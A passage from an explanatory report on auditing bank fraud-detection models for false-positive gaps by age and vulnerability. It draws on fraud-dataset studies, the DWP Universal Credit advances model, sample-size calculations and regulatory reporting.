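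With the second filter, a genuine payment by an older customer is twice as likely to raise an alarm as one by a younger customer. With the third, the bank misses 60% of the scams against older people. The first treats genuine customers the same regardless of age, and victims too, but its alerts about younger customers are more often wrong.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, asks readers which measure they would equalise for a tuberculosis test and for a tool that decides who stays in jail before trial. A hold resembles the tuberculosis test because a quick check can correct a mistake, so the bank should worry most about missing more scams in one group than another. An account freeze is closer to pretrial detention, so the bank should give priority to equalising false-positive rates.

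A gap in false-positive rates between age groups doesn't show what caused it. The most useful next check is the share of scams among payments just above the threshold for stopping a payment. If that share is 2% for every age group, the bank is applying the same standard of evidence, and the gap reflects real differences in risk or the limits of the model. If it is 2% for younger customers and 1% for older ones, the bank is stopping older customers' payments on weaker evidence and should recalibrate.

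Older and younger people use their accounts differently, so auditors can also compare similar payments from each group, such as first payments of more than £1,000 to a new recipient. But they should choose carefully what else to match. If the model treats a landline number as a sign of risk, comparing only customers with landlines would hide the effect on older people, who are more likely to have one.

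Auditors should report both the difference between two groups' false-positive rates and their ratio. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) tested a screening rule on US census records. An alert required a set number of matching attributes. With three matches, the false-alert rate was 69.6% in the most exposed group and 16.9% in the least exposed. With seven, it was 7.7% and 0.1%. The difference fell from 53 percentage points to under eight, while the ratio rose from about 4 to 107. A bank that raises its threshold could therefore truthfully report that the disparity had improved or worsened, depending on which measure it used.

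### Age gaps in fraud models

No bank seems to have published false-positive rates by age for authorised payment scams. The best-known evidence concerns a different fraud, in which criminals open accounts using stolen or invented identities. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022), from the fraud-software company Feedzai and the University of Porto, introduced the Bank Account Fraud datasets, six sets of a million artificial applications each, modelled on a real bank's. In the basic version, 1.8% of applications by people over 50 were fraudulent, compared with 0.9% of the rest.

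Jesus and colleagues trained 100 models and set each model's threshold to flag 5% of genuine applications. The models that caught the most fraud were more than three times as likely to flag a genuine older applicant as a genuine younger one. Since older people made 23% of applications, this implies false-positive rates of roughly 11% for older applicants and 3% for younger ones. A bank that monitored only the overall 5% rate would miss this difference.

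Jesus and colleagues suggest that the fraud rate may be higher among older applicants because criminals prefer to impersonate older people, to whom banks offer more credit. Genuine older applicants would then be wrongly flagged more often because criminals impersonate people their age. When the researchers equalised the fraud rates across age groups, many models produced a smaller gap between the groups. The outcomes cover only applicants whom the bank accepted, although it had screened out few people beforehand. The models were also built without any attempt at fairness, so the result shows what can happen but does not estimate how today's payment filters perform.

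Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025), in *Fair for a few*, used the same data and found that basic models flagged older applicants 16 to 53 times as often as younger ones. The highest ratio came from a model that caught almost no fraud, so it is based on very few flags. The lowest came from a model that caught 34% of fraud. After the researchers balanced the data to have equal numbers of older and younger applicants, and of fraudulent and genuine applications, the ratio fell to between 1.14 and 1.22.

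This improvement is probably misleading. The balanced models had a precision of 77% to 82% with an accuracy of 75% to 79%, which is impossible when about 1% of applications are fraudulent. The test data therefore seem to have been balanced too, so the ratios don't show how the models would treat real applicants.

The measure is also poorly suited to false alarms, because it counts flags on fraudsters as well as on genuine people. In the training data, 3.5% of applications from older people were fraudulent, compared with 1.0% of those from younger people. A filter that made no mistakes would therefore flag older applicants at about 3.5 times the rate of younger ones and fail the usual test, which accepts ratios from 0.8 to 1.2.

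The two studies also give conflicting figures for older applicants. Jesus and colleagues count people over 50 as 23% of the applicants, while Yalcin and colleagues count those aged 50 or more as 4.3%. The second group should be larger because it includes 50-year-olds, so one description must be wrong. An audit needs a definition of "older" that another person can use to identify the same group.

A newer approach is to test whether a model would give the same score to two people who differ only in age. Dong and Quan (2026), in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, train a model to meet this standard, and their tests include the same fraud data. The standard doesn't replace a comparison of false alarms, because a model that ignored age would pass even if it relied on details that stand in for age, a risk Dong and Quan point out.

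The closest thing to a published audit of a live system comes from the British welfare system. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, a payment for people on low incomes. DWP provided 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Its *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) covers the same year.

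*DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, from Britain's public spending watchdog, the NAO, reports that the analysis found the model referred too many claimants aged 45 and over and too many foreign nationals for review. These claimants were more likely to have to find extra evidence. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024, released through a freedom of information request, had already found gaps by age, disability, marital status and nationality. These findings are evidence of an age gap in a system that makes real decisions, but referral gaps are not false-positive rates, and few claimants are of pension age.

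### How many payments the audit needs

Suppose the true false-positive rate is 1.0% for younger customers and 1.5% for older ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, the auditors need about 7,700 confirmed genuine payments from each group. The calculation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.010 × 0.990 + 0.015 × 0.985) / (0.015 − 0.010)² ≈ 7,700

With only 1,000 payments per group, the auditors would detect the gap about one time in six. Lower error rates need far larger samples. The auditors need about 15,600 payments per group to tell 0.5% from 0.75%, and about 450,000 to tell a rate of one false alarm in 5,700 from a rate 1.5 times as high.

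Payments by the same person are not independent, because a filter that wrongly flags a customer once will probably do so again. If each customer contributes ten payments, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the required sample rises from 7,700 payments to about 14,600. Auditors should therefore include many customers with a few payments each.

A large bank has many payments to sample but may have few from small groups of customers. If 2% of payments come from customers with a vulnerability flag, a random sample would need 385,000 payments to include 7,700 of theirs. Sampling that group more heavily and adjusting the totals afterwards requires a much smaller sample. When a group is still too small, auditors can combine several quarters or report a wide range, but they should not describe the lack of a clear difference as equal treatment.

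Testing many groups can turn up gaps that don't exist. An audit that makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one such false finding. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) offers a method for checking many overlapping groups. Applied to COMPAS data on 6,781 defendants, the method found unusually high false-positive rates in most groups under 25, a pattern that a comparison by race alone would miss. Banks could use it to check groups such as recently bereaved customers over 80 who bank by phone.

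### Testing the vulnerability flag

The share of scam claims that British firms attribute to vulnerable customers ranges from 2% to 38%. Differences between the firms' customers may explain part of this range. Frontier Economics found that large banks that had signed the old voluntary refund code generally identified more victims as vulnerable than other firms did, which suggests that how firms label customers also matters.

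Banks with identical fraud filters can report different gaps in false positives if they label different shares of their customers as vulnerable. Suppose that 20% of each bank's customers are truly vulnerable, and that the false-positive rate is 1.5% for them and 1.0% for everyone else. A bank that labels only 2% of its customers as vulnerable, all of them correctly, would report rates of 1.5% for labelled customers and 1.09% for the others. A bank that labels 38%, including all the truly vulnerable ones, would report 1.26% and 1.0%. The gap would be 0.41 percentage points at the first bank and 0.26 at the second.

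The bank should test the flag before using it. It can ask staff in different teams to assess the same 100 anonymised case files independently, then measure how often they agree. The auditors can also count how many customers with a registered power of attorney or bereavement have a flag. These circumstances don't always make someone vulnerable, but if one team flags 80% of these customers and another 10%, the flag depends more on the team than on the customer.

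The timing of the vulnerability flag also matters, because staff often learn about a customer's circumstances while handling a scam claim. If an auditor uses current flags, the vulnerable group will include many customers who were flagged as a result of being scammed, and its base rate of scams will look too high.

The definition of "scam" also varies between firms. In the data Frontier Economics analysed, five firms rejected 20% of claims by value as civil disputes with a trader, while others rejected 2% or less. Some firms screen out such disputes on the first phone call and never record them, whereas firms that take claims through an online form may record them all. An alert on a payment to a bad builder could therefore count as correct at one bank and as a false alarm at another. Regulators would need to settle both definitions before comparing firms.

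### Acting on the results

Before a bank sees the audit results, it should decide which findings would make it change the system. The limits in this table are judgements, and the bank should revise them after its first audit.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A group's false-positive rate is at least 1.25 times that of customers aged 40–64, and chance is an unlikely explanation | Find the cause within a month and correct the model |
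| The share of scams just above the threshold is clearly lower for one group | Recalibrate that group's scores |
| The slowest tenth of releases for any group takes more than a day | Add staff or another way to release payments, and raise the threshold until the queue clears |
| More than 20% of a group's sampled outcomes are unknown | Try other ways to reach those customers before comparing rates |
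| Staff agree on fewer than 80% of vulnerability test cases | Rewrite the guidance and repeat the test |

A lower threshold for older customers is rarely the right correction, for the same reasons that apply when a bank first sets the threshold. More often, the model has misinterpreted harmless behavior, such as a slow typist's long pauses.

The fraud team should not be able to change the threshold permanently on its own, because its managers answer for missed scams but rarely for false alarms. It could lower the threshold in an emergency, but the change should expire after a week unless an executive responsible for customer treatment approves it. The estimated costs of missed scams and false alarms need the same independent approval. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) warns that a model tuned to avoid missed fraud, without a reviewed limit on false alarms, can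 decline some groups disproportionately even if it isn't given their protected characteristics.

The bank should publish each group's false-positive rate, the share of scams caught, release times, the share of unknown outcomes and appeal results, with margins of error and sample sizes. It can also publish when and why it changed the threshold, but not the threshold itself, which would help criminals. The public register entry for the benefits model, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, includes fields for the responsible team and the senior official who answers for it. A bank could publish the same details for its own model.

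Published rates also need a clearly defined denominator. The PSR reported that victims got back 88% of the money they lost in the first year of the British refund rule. Frontier Economics put the figure for January to September 2025 at 65%, mainly because it included losses that the rule excludes or only partly covers. A bank could similarly lower its false-positive rate by leaving out payments it released within an hour.

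### What regulators ask for

Regulators collect data mostly on scams. The PSR required the 14 largest British banking groups to report how much scam money they refunded, how many scam payments their customers sent and how many they received. It published the results for each firm, but its updates since October 2024 have covered the market as a whole. None of these measures counts genuine payments that a bank stopped, so a bank could improve its ranking by stopping every first payment to a new recipient. The FCA expects banks to keep records of payments they hold for the longer period allowed by the 2024 rules, but it has not required them to report the figures regularly.

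No regulator in the four countries appears to require firms to publish a false-positive rate by age or vulnerability. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 provides for regulated businesses to report scam intelligence. Singapore's police publish how many customers they warn and how many scams they disrupt, but not how many warnings were mistaken. American banks must report suspicious activity confidentially to the Treasury. FINRA requires brokerage firms to keep records of their holds on older customers' money, and the FCC requires phone companies to give customers a list of blocked calls on request.

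### Signs of a bad audit

Until regulators require one, readers will have to judge the audits that firms choose to publish. These signs should make them doubt the results:

- The audit counts abandoned payments as savings. The benefits department was stricter, claiming less than £5 million over three years from about 7,000 requests that its staff had rejected, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. Even that total may include genuine claimants whom staff turned down by mistake.
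- It uses complaints as the error rate. If customers under 40 complain about one false alarm in 20 and those over 85 about one in 200, the older group will seem to suffer a tenth as many mistakes when the true numbers are equal.
- It finds "no significant difference" but does not give the number of genuine payments in each group.
- It tests one characteristic and declares the model fair. The screening in *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) uses postal codes to estimate customers' race, and checks whether the details that drive the score differ in importance between groups. It found no significant differences, but that test can't reveal an age gap, and it doesn't count false alarms for any group.
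- It leaves out people whom staff could not reach, or customers who closed their accounts after a block.
- The team that sets the threshold also chose the sample, and nobody outside the bank can repeat the calculation.
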